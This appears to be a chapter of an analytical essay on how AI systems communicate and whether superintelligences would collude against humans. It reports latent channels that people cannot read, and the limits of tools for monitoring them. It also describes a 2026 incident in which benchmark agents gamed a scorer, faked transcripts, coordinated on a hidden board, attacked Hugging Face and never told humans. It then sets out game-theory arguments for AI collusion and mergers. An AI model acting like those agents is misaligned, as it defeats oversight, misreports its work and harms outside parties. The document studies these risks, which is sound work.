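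Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a method called LatentMAS, which needs no extra training. In one version, four copies of the same model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver:

1. The planner reads the question and its instructions.
2. Instead of picking a word, it takes its final internal state, multiplies it by a fixed matrix so that it resembles an ordinary input, and feeds it back in. It does this up to 80 times.
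3. At every step, each layer of the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. Later steps use the keys to find relevant earlier steps and the values to retrieve what those steps contained. The whole store is the KV cache, which is a kind of working memory.
4. The critic receives the planner's entire cache, puts it in front of its own, and carries on as if it had done the planner's work itself. The refiner and the solver do the same in turn.
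5. The solver writes the answer in words.

Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS on nine benchmarks and report accuracy up to 14.6 percent higher than the systems they compared it with, answers about four times as fast, and 71 to 84 percent fewer tokens. The gain in accuracy was often much smaller. On a set of easy science questions, copies of a medium-sized model did slightly worse with LatentMAS (98.8 percent correct) than when they exchanged text (99.1 percent).

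The critic can use the planner's cache directly because the two are copies, but different models need a translator. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that was first trained to turn the sender's cache into the cache the receiver would have built from the same text, then adjusted until the receiver gave good answers. When only the sender had seen the question, it did better than both text and an earlier translator in 33 of 36 tests on pairs of models from one family. It also worked between a Mistral model and a Qwen model, which come from different companies. Two rival superintelligences could therefore probably build a latent link, but each would need access to the other's internal states, and their owners might refuse.

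Other papers report larger gains in speed. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, found their method 8.5 times as fast as text when the two models started with different information. Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, proposes a simple blending of caches. With this method, the receiver started its answer up to 12.2 times sooner than with text, and accuracy was up to 8.6 percentage points higher than a single model's.

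A better answer doesn't prove that the receiver used the message. *Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the receiver a message about a different question. In the five cases examined, which included LatentMAS, the switch changed accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, even where the whole system did 15 points better than the receiver alone. On one set of science questions, LatentMAS gained almost five points, and only 0.6 of them depended on getting the right message. Where a method has a trained translator, the training itself may have improved the receiver. LatentMAS has no such training, so its gain must have another explanation. Perhaps the extra memory helps even when it is about a different question.

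Wu and colleagues then built a method in which the content of the messages does matter. The sender drafts an answer in words and transmits the internal states it formed while writing. A very small model answered 37 percent of general-knowledge questions correctly by itself. It got 78 percent with messages from a larger model, but only 36 percent when the messages were about the wrong questions. Given the same drafts as text, it got 72 percent. The six-point difference suggests that the internal states contained useful information missing from the words.

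These are small models, and it isn't clear how much larger ones would gain. The results show that two models can exchange useful information in a form that people can't read. But the questions were mostly about school science, mathematics and general knowledge, so a person who could read the messages would have easily understood them.

### Ideas beyond human understanding

Nobody has shown that there are ideas a superintelligence could grasp and people never could, and it is hard to say what evidence for one would look like. The usual argument starts from animals. A chimpanzee can't learn calculus, however patiently someone teaches it, and the philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that human minds may likewise be closed to some ideas. Human working memory also holds only about four items at a time. People get round this by treating a group of parts as one item, as a chess player does with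 a familiar arrangement of pieces, but this might not work for an idea with a thousand parts that made sense only together.

The physicist David Deutsch has replied that people differ from chimpanzees in kind. He argues that a person with enough paper and time can carry out any computation that a machine can, so nothing a machine works out is beyond human reach in principle. But a person can carry out a computation without understanding it, and doing it by hand would take too long. A model that uses a trillion weights for each token needs about two trillion steps of arithmetic per token, which would take a person more than 60,000 years at one step a second. Deutsch may be right about what is possible in principle, but that is little help to someone who needs to know within days what two machines are planning.

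Teaching could help people follow at least some of what a superintelligence discovers. Researchers at Google DeepMind extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any human player, and showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four got better at solving positions of that kind. But grandmasters are very good students, and chess may be easier to teach than the subjects a superintelligence would work on.

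People need to understand less to use a summary. A patient can make a sensible decision about an operation without knowing everything the surgeon knows, if the surgeon describes the risks honestly. Just as the patient can ask a second surgeon, people could ask the second superintelligence to check the first one's summary. This check works only if the two systems have no reason to give the same false account.

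People can check some claims without trusting whoever makes them. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole announced that 2^67 − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. By his own account, finding those factors took him three years of Sundays, but anyone can check the multiplication by hand in a few minutes. Computers can also check some proofs that people cannot. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal balls. After several years, the referees said they were 99 percent certain of the proof but could not check all the computer calculations it relied on. Hales then led a team that rewrote it so that a computer could check every step, and they finished in 2014. People can know that such a theorem is true without following the whole proof, as long as they understand the statement and trust the checking program.

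A person can even check a claim about something he can't perceive. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, secretly swaps them or doesn't, and asks the friend whether he did. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess. The chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers the man can be confident that the balls differ, even though he can't see the difference. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a checker with modest computing power can use similar questions to test a very large class of mathematical claims, however clever or dishonest the other side is.

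Such methods need a precise claim, and nobody knows how to make "This plan will be good for people" precise enough for a computer to check this way. People could also verify every theorem that two machines chose to show them and still not know what else the machines had discussed.

### Turning internal states into words

Researchers can also try to read a model's internal states directly. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) built a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer of a model, they calculated how a small change in the internal state would affect what the model is likely to say, immediately or later. They averaged the results over a thousand texts to find what a state tends to make the model say across contexts.

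The result is one matrix per layer. The lens computes token scores as roughly WJh, where h is an internal state, J is the matrix for its layer, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final state into token scores. The researchers take the short list of highest-scoring words as a description of the state.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. As it did so, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the request nor the answer, as well as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In a model they had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests, it showed "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised that it was being tested without mentioning it.

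A company that ran two models with a latent link between them could presumably use the lens on the internal states behind the messages. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the tool has clear limits. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Its output is mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and much of what a model computes never takes a form that the lens can put into words. The lens also lists words without showing how they relate. If a message between two models produced "bridge", "Tuesday" and "steel", an overseer would still have to guess whether it was about a delivery or an attack.

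The lens also describes everything in the model's existing vocabulary, which comes from people. This is fine for a code, which puts a familiar idea in an unfamiliar form. But if a superintelligence had a concept that people have no word for, the lens could at best return the nearest existing words. A scholar in 1700 who used a perfect version of such a tool on a modern physicist's thoughts about quarks might have read "small", "three" and "inside". Starting from those words, a patient teacher might have helped him understand much more.

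## What AI agents have done so far when they talk to each other

AI systems still talk to each other mostly in words, so people can read what they write. The smallest recorded case involved two copies of one model with no task, and the largest involved about 1,200 agents (AI systems that take many steps towards a goal on their own), most of which joined an attack on a company. None of these systems was a superintelligence, and many of the conversations were between copies of one model, so the cases are weak evidence about two superintelligences from rival laboratories. They are better evidence about whether AI systems left alone with each other drift away from human concerns.

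### Two copies of Claude with nothing to do

In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on how it had tested the model. Its researchers had connected two copies of the model and told them little more than that they had complete freedom. In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. Then they thanked each other profusely. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

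Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many different starting points. The company said it had not trained the model to behave this way.

The last messages carry almost no information because the next symbol is easy to predict, though they look a little like a private code. Unlike Fredkin's Sam and George, these two copies gradually stopped telling each other anything.

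The set-up was partly responsible for the drift into spiritual talk. When the researchers let the copies end a conversation at any point, the copies stopped after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual talk began. But the same drift appeared within 50 turns in about 13 percent of safety tests, even though the model had a task or role in them, sometimes a harmful one.

Scott Alexander's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, on Astral Codex Ten, attributes the drift to a small bias that accumulates when a model talks to itself. If each reply were 10 percent warmer than the last, the thirtieth would be about 16 times as warm as the first. Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish were asked about this explanation in *Claude Finds God*. Bowman thought it was about right, and that training had taught Claude to take conversations in a warm and curious direction.

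Their interviewer, Clara Collier, reasonably objected that a loop of this kind should make the conversation more and more manic, but these conversations calm down and end in near silence. Fish agreed that the changes of phase were odd, and was surprised that this one tendency so consistently overrode all of Claude's others. The models may be following a pattern from human writing, in which spiritual rapture often ends in stillness, but nobody has shown this.

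A language model may write about consciousness even without a second AI. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, each running alone with instructions to keep attending to its own processing, regularly claimed to have experiences. Language models may therefore tend to write about consciousness when they have no subject except themselves.

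Models other than Claude also drift this way. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all reached the spiritual phases in the first half of their dialogues and stayed there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge that sorted the dialogues into phases, so a check by human readers would be useful.

Newer Claude models have moved on to other topics. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an outside summary of tests that Anthropic reported in April 2026, the most common main topic for Claude Sonnet 4 was consciousness, at about 72 percent of conversations. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was performativity, at about 46 percent. The later Claude Mythos Preview talked mostly about uncertainty, and 55 percent of its conversations ended in coherent loops instead of bliss or emoji (*Section 7* of the same summary).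 Because the most common topic between two copies of a model can change completely within a year, it would be unwise to use it to predict a superintelligence's interests.

Models from different companies also affect each other. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model. Claude Haiku's partners tended to adopt its style, including its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano easily adopted the styles of its partners.

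Ko and Geiping also conclude that each model has its own typical ending when it debates itself. One of their measures supports this less than it seems to. They divide the average squared distance between two models' final messages by the spread of one model's own final messages, and treat any score above 1 as a sign that the two models end in different places. But the average distance always includes that spread, so the score can't be below 1. Two models with the same spread would score about 2 even if their final messages overlapped completely, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The measure is better evidence that repeated debates by the same model ended in similar places.

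### Moltbook

Moltbook opened on January 28, 2026, as a forum where only AI agents could post. Most agents ran on OpenClaw, software for running a personal AI assistant. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that within three days, more than 150,000 agents had registered and were publishing nearly 43,000 posts a day. They discussed whether they were conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans called Crustafarianism, declared humanity obsolete, and appeared to be inventing a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

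This closely resembles the speculation, but people were behind much of it. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed. The news site 404 Media found that a security flaw let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most popular screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

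Li tried to measure how much humans influenced the agents' posts. An OpenClaw agent wakes up on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, and decides whether to post. If its owner tells it to post something, the post can come at any time. Li therefore measured how irregularly each agent posted, by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. An agent that waits 3.5, 4 and 4.5 hours scores about 0.1, and one that waits 1, 1 and 10 hours scores just over 1. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15 percent scored below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous. About 55 percent scored above 1, which he counts as human-influenced, and the other 30 percent were unclear.

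He also looked for the first agents to post about six viral subjects. None of the six clearly began with an autonomous agent. Four led back to agents with signs of human involvement, one came from the site's design, and one was mixed.

An outage on Moltbook supports the method. The site went offline for 44 hours, and afterwards every owner had to log their agent in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after it came back, 88 percent had irregular timing, which makes sense if those agents belonged to the owners who were paying attention.

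However, regular timing doesn't show that an agent chose its own subject. An owner could write "you are a prophet" in the agent's settings and then leave it alone for a week. Li found no significant link between an agent's timing and signs of human influence in its posts, such as advertising. He takes this to mean that the two measure different kinds of influence. If so, 15 percent is probably too high an estimate for the share of agents free of human direction. On the other hand, an agent whose computer kept crashing would look human-influenced even if nobody had touched it.

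*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) takes the forum at face value, describing more than two million registered agents with no human users in the loop. Li's findings make the absence of humans hard to accept. They also cast doubt on the more alarming reports, reviewed in *The Moltbook Files* (2026), of agents acting in coordinated swarms and sending out secret access keys. Li found that four accounts produced 32 percent of all comments, so the coordination may have been the work of their owners.

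The agents that seemed to act on their own hardly talked to each other. Nearly 94 percent of comments were direct replies to a post, with no discussion below them, and an agent that received a comment almost never commented back. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the forum may be largely a shallow imitation of human behaviour online. The two Claudes behaved very differently, but an agent that runs every few hours and writes one comment each time has little chance to develop anything with a partner. Moltbook shows that agents will produce manifestos against humanity when they have an audience, but it is poor evidence that they want what those manifestos describe.

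### The message board of July 2026

A case at OpenAI is much stronger evidence that agents can organise themselves, because nobody told them to contact each other and investigators could read their reasoning.

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. To pass a task, an agent had to obtain a secret string of characters by using one particular flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. By one estimate, 30 to 40 percent of the targets were impossible to exploit in the required way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a storage system they shared.

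The main account of AI agents talking to each other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It describes a message board that began on the evening of July 8 with a request for help. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

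### What the messages were like

The messages were in English, but not as anyone would speak it. A typical one was a single string of capitals and underscores that began with "zz" and gave the sender, the time, the content and a label for replies. After one agent tried a risky experiment and stopped sending messages, another warned, "CONFIRMED_PERMANENT_DO_NOT_DUPLICATE_ANYONE_TEST". The agents also gave some ordinary words special meanings. An agent was "poisoned" if it had already seen its secret string in a way that it thought would disqualify it.

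Most of the raw traffic consisted of some 5,000 files, which the agents had cut into about a million pieces because each entry on the board had to be short. The agents used common formats, and the investigators could decode most of the files. Of the other messages that the investigators could classify, just over half shared information or ideas, more than a quarter were questions or requests, and about a tenth were results.

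The agents developed several conventions in about five days. They wrote HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to block a plan. Two agents separately invented a personal mailbox. Nobody wrote to the first one, but other agents copied the second. When agents began to worry about impersonation, some started adding cryptographic signatures to prove that their messages came from the same sender. At least 19 agents posted the keys needed to check these signatures. But one agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature, and another proposed a fairly risky step and gave everyone about 40 seconds to veto it.

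People could read all this, but there was far too much of it. At an average of 20 words each, 70,000 messages would take about 100 hours to read. The agents' chains of thought, the notes that a model writes to itself as it works, were harder to get through. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. If each were two million fragments long, one person reading day and night would need about 15 years to read them all.

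Wijk and colleagues therefore used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. These copies made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have caught any.

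The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. The agents learned to make a transcript show a different action from the one they had taken, and about 7 percent contained such fakes. The fakes investigators found were small tests, and the agents seemed to be trying to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer rather than people. But the same technique could mislead people too, even an overseer who reads every word.

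The speed and volume of the exchange were serious obstacles to following it, the code was a minor one, and nothing suggests that any of the ideas were beyond human understanding. The agents could not exchange internal states directly, so we can infer little from this case about machines that can.

### How the agents divided the work

The most important early coordinator called itself PHASEONE[big]. In its reasoning, it wrote, "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything." While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

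One shared project had a rule that only its owner could make changes. When the owner disappeared, another agent considered whether breaking the rule was worse than doing nothing. It looked for a precedent, announced a countdown, heard no objection and took over. The owner later returned and thanked it. In other cases, agents overwrote each other's work and complained about it.

Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them. The coordinator assigned "recruiters" to find agents with little computing budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One recruiter pressed a reluctant agent by arguing that it was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, while the results could save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent seems to have gone ahead.

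Almost all of this effort went into one aim. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the secret string for any task, but they had read a paper about the benchmark and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. They wanted to make a cheat look legitimate, and they attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

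| What the agent's reasoning mentioned | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program that it had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

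Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels in detail. The categories overlap because an agent could have several motives, but none of the categories is hostility to people.

The agents knew they were breaking the rules. One wrote: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Ethical doubts rarely stopped them, but one agent refused to join because it regarded the activity as malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, which it considered social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea.

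The investigators searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none did. Some noted that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it. Others posted their concerns on the message board instead. For several days the agents treated each other as the authority on what was allowed, though they had no plan to exclude people.

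### Do agents cooperate by default?

Sean Goedecke, who writes about software and AI, draws the opposite conclusion from the same case. He quotes an agent that wrote "Help peer, but our task doesn't benefit", then reasoned that it should help anyway because another agent might have more time to find a method that everyone could use. He thinks this agent helped because it expected something in return, and that this suggests current models don't cooperate by default or treat another copy's task as their own. He adds that the instructions models write for agents working under them can be brutal.

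His reading fits that quotation but not all of the evidence. Some agents set up automatic reports to tell the board how the scorer behaved after they submitted their answers. An agent stopped running when it submitted, so it couldn't gain anything from its own report. One such agent wrote that it wouldn't see the result but that helping would be altruistic. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents usually shared their discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, and didn't seem to try to take advantage of others' work without contributing.

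A little altruism is enough to explain the sacrifices, though. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2 percent chance of passing its own task, and that an experiment will end this chance but raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It would give up 0.02 expected passes to add three among the others, so it would volunteer even if it cared about another agent's success only a hundredth as much as its own. An agent with more to lose could be less generous. The one that had first suggested the automatic reports deleted its own just before submitting, because it thought the risk to its task was too great.

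The agents may also have been doing what OpenAI had taught them. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigation did not cover how far this explained their behaviour. OpenAI also removed some details about how the research model had been trained. An agent trained to follow a coordinator's instructions might follow them just as readily on an unauthorised board. Since about 95 percent of the agents were copies of one model, we can learn little from their behaviour about how systems from rival companies would treat each other.

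Models have cooperated less in controlled experiments. *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al., 2025) had models play simple games against each other many times. In one game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single betrayal. In another, the players did best by taking turns to get their preferred result, but GPT-4 did this only after the researchers asked it to predict its partner's move first. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) gave groups of models a choice between keeping money and paying into a common pool. OpenAI's o1 reasoning models cooperated less well than some models that did less reasoning. Greater intelligence therefore doesn't guarantee cooperation, at least in a game where every contribution costs the contributor money, unlike on the message board,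 where an agent could share a discovery and still have it.

AI agents might also cooperate because they prefer other AIs. In *AI–AI Bias*, Walter Laurito and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between items such as products, some described by people and others by language models. The models chose the items with AI-written descriptions more often than human judges did. But a preference for a familiar style, regardless of who wrote the text, could produce this result, so it isn't evidence of loyalty to other machines. The preference could still put people at a disadvantage if AI systems made many such choices.

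The July case is the closest thing so far to AI systems organising among themselves and leaving people out. The agents took hours to start and days to develop a working division of labour, so a superintelligence would hardly need longer. But the agents' goal came from people. They pursued a passing score on the task OpenAI had given them so persistently that about 700 of them attacked another company for clues about how to get one.

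## Would superintelligences cooperate with each other and exclude humans?

The agents on the message board were nearly all copies of one model, and all were trying to get a passing score. Two superintelligences from rival laboratories might have incompatible goals, and each would be the other's most dangerous opponent. Yudkowsky has argued that they would still cooperate with each other and exclude humans.

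### Yudkowsky's argument

MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, argues that superintelligences would cooperate with each other and exclude humans. According to point 34, people can't take part in coordination schemes between superintelligences. If there are 20 superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity, Yudkowsky sees an obvious equilibrium in which "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". He adds in point 35 that people can't protect themselves by playing such systems off against each other, because sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent.

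With the unstated steps filled in, the argument is roughly this:

1. Several superintelligences exist, and all of them are misaligned.
2. Each would gain more from a bargain with the others than from a fight.
3. They can rely on each other to keep the bargain, because each can reason about the others' code.
4. People can't reason reliably about that code, so they can't tell which promises a superintelligence will keep.
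5. Including people would cost the superintelligences something and gain them nothing.
6. They therefore make a bargain among themselves and leave people out.

In an example from Yudkowsky, a laboratory has one AI design nanotechnology and another check the design. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design, even if it doesn't know what the checker wants. The checker verifies the commitment and approves the design. In a simpler version, the design contains hidden code for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the two AIs. A superhuman checker will notice the code, but people won't.

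The systems may not need to see each other's exact code. Yudkowsky allows for them to reason from probabilities about what that code might be.

### Programs that read each other

The theory behind the third step starts from the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose once, separately, whether to cooperate or defect:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3 each | 0 for the first, 5 for the second |
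| First player defects | 5 for the first, 0 for the second | 1 each |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). Two rational players therefore both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a game in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other before it acts. One such program cooperates if the other is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each player gets a payoff of 3. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The players don't need to like each other or have a court to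 enforce a contract, because each program checks the other's code before acting.

However, two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither player can get a payoff above 1 by switching to a different program. So letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Cooperation between exact copies is also fragile. The mathematician Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a comment to one of the programs makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Rival laboratories are unlikely to build identical superintelligences, so this version of the theory does little to support Yudkowsky's argument.

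### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a more tolerant program called FairBot. It cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its rules of proof are sound, it never cooperates with a defector and so never gets 0.

When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, and it is hard to see why either should go first. But they do cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. The argument goes as follows:

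1. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If it has a proof, each FairBot can find a proof that the other will cooperate.
3. Each then cooperates, because its code tells it to, and so the statement is true.
4. The formal system can follow this reasoning by inspecting the two programs, so it can prove that the statement is true if it has a proof.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove the statement. Both programs find the proof, and both get 3.

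This works even if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages or use somewhat different rules of proof. It also works for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough. Two superintelligences could therefore cooperate in this way without being copies of each other.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 3 when defecting would earn it 5. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw, and their PrudentBot corrects it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It earns 3 with itself and with FairBot, but it earns 5 by defecting against a program that always cooperates.

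A person playing against PrudentBot can't read its code, so they can't make their cooperation depend on its cooperation. They can only cooperate blindly, which scores 0, or defect, which scores 1. The machines score 3 with each other, without any hostility to people, because they can check each other's code.

Trusting the machine by default doesn't help. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell asked what happens when a program that defects unless it finds proof that the other will cooperate meets one that cooperates unless it finds proof that the other will defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues answered this for one proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so by symmetry they must do opposite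 things. The first program never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while the second cooperates and gets 0. An overseer who trusts an AI until someone proves that it is treacherous is in a similar position to the second program.

These games have only one round, though. When people deal with each other repeatedly, they can stop cooperating after the first betrayal, if they are still able to.

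### Merging goals

The second step of the argument, that a bargain beats a fight, doesn't depend on reading code. Suppose two superintelligences want the same 100 units of resources and have equal chances of winning a fight that would destroy 20. The winner gets the remaining 80, so each can expect 40 on average. An even split gives each 50, and any other split that gives both more than 40 also beats fighting.

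Two superintelligences can both gain from avoiding a fight even if one is stronger. Suppose 100 units are at stake and a fight would destroy 20. If one system has a 70 percent chance of winning, it expects 56 units from a fight and the other expects 24. If they don't fight and split the 20 units they save equally, they get 66 and 34. But they have to agree roughly on the odds. If each thinks it would win 70 percent of the time, each demands at least 56 units, and they can't both get that out of 100.

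The two systems also have to keep the bargain. A lottery with the same 70–30 odds would save the 20 units, but if the stronger system loses and then attacks anyway, the weaker one's overall chance of winning falls from 30 percent to 9 percent. The weaker system would be foolish to agree to the lottery without some guarantee that the stronger one will accept the result.

Superintelligences could cooperate by merging. In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compares two ways for companies to work together. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and accept missed deals when one knows something the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates more trouble with managers and employees who pursue their own interests. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive to AIs than to companies, because two AIs could build a third to pursue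 the goals of both.

The two systems could build the third where both can watch, then gradually hand their resources over to it. If each transfers 1 percent at a time, neither risks much by going first. Once the transfer is complete, neither has any resources left to fight with.

Choosing the third system's goal takes some care. If a unit of wire makes a million paperclips or 1.1 million staples, an AI that maximises the total number of both will make only staples. The paperclip system would foresee this and reject that goal. If the AI instead maximises the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of staples, it will use half the wire for each.

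Dai returned to the subject in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, partly in reply to the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. He argued that retirees need laws that protect their property, but don't need neighbours who share their values. Dai answered that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so they would have no reason to preserve laws that also protect people.

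He also concludes that letting people shut an AI down or change its goals, which makes it safer for them, could leave it at a disadvantage among AIs that merge. Such an AI is a poor partner for a merger because people could then change the merged system.

Kokotajlo and four co-authors imagined a merger of this kind in *AI 2027*, a scenario they published in April 2025. In one ending, the leading American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned, and they design a joint successor that their governments believe will enforce a peace treaty. The successor instead serves the two AIs' goals and later kills almost everyone. In the other ending, the American AI works for its makers, and the Chinese AI makes a deal with it that betrays the Chinese government. The scenario shows that people could sign such a bargain without knowing what was in it, and that they could benefit from one if an AI negotiating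 it represented them, but it isn't evidence that either ending would happen.

### An alliance without reading code

Some people who worry about AI think misaligned superintelligences would join forces even if they couldn't read each other's code, because powerful rivals often cooperate. In 1884 and 1885, delegates from 14 states met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming territory in Africa. Several of those states deeply distrusted each other but still negotiated together, and no African ruler was invited.

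On this view, the outcome depends on communication. Rivals who talk constantly can adjust a deal many times, and each adjustment favours those taking part. A local ruler who meets each rival once a month may make a good offer, but by the next meeting the rivals have discussed it and found a deal that is better for both of them. Two superintelligences could complete a million rounds of negotiation between two emails from a human diplomat.

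Superintelligences might even cooperate without exchanging messages. Barasz and colleagues trace this idea to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be fully rational should both cooperate. Because they reason the same way, they will make the same choice, so either both cooperate and get 3 each or both defect and get 1 each. If better reasoners become more alike, superintelligences could predict each other in this way, and people, who reason differently, would be left out.

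This argument is weaker when the players have to divide something. Two identical reasoners who each demand 60 of the 100 units will end up fighting. They could avoid this by both choosing an even split, but that choice is less obvious if one is stronger or if they disagree about what counts as even. Players that reason alike can also have different goals.

Frequent communication doesn't guarantee peace. Many of the states that met in Berlin were at war with each other by 1916, and they fought partly in Africa, using African soldiers and porters. The alliance argument makes it plausible that people would have no say in what the machines decided, but it is less convincing as a reason to think the machines would stay allies.

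### Could the machines trust each other?

Duclaux and colleagues study how much the machines would have to know about each other by giving each program only partial information about its opponent. They prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing the information available to the other, the stable outcomes in which each player commits to one program are the same as in the ordinary game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

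They also ran simulations with eight simple programs, slightly different payoffs, and a rule under which successful programs spread. In one set, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80 percent sure that their opponent was of a kind they would cooperate with. Every simulated population reached full cooperation when 48 percent of the uncertainty about the opponent was removed, but full cooperation was impossible at 47 percent. When programs needed to be only 50 percent sure, removing 7 or 14 percent of the uncertainty was enough, depending on whether the information was about the opponent's code or its behaviour. Programs that cooperated only when certain needed full transparency.

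These results lend some support to Yudkowsky's argument, because they suggest that informed guesses may be enough. But each program had only eight possible opponents and was given the list in advance. A superintelligence could be almost any program, including one designed to resemble a trustworthy program. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a wide gap between their toy programs and large neural networks.

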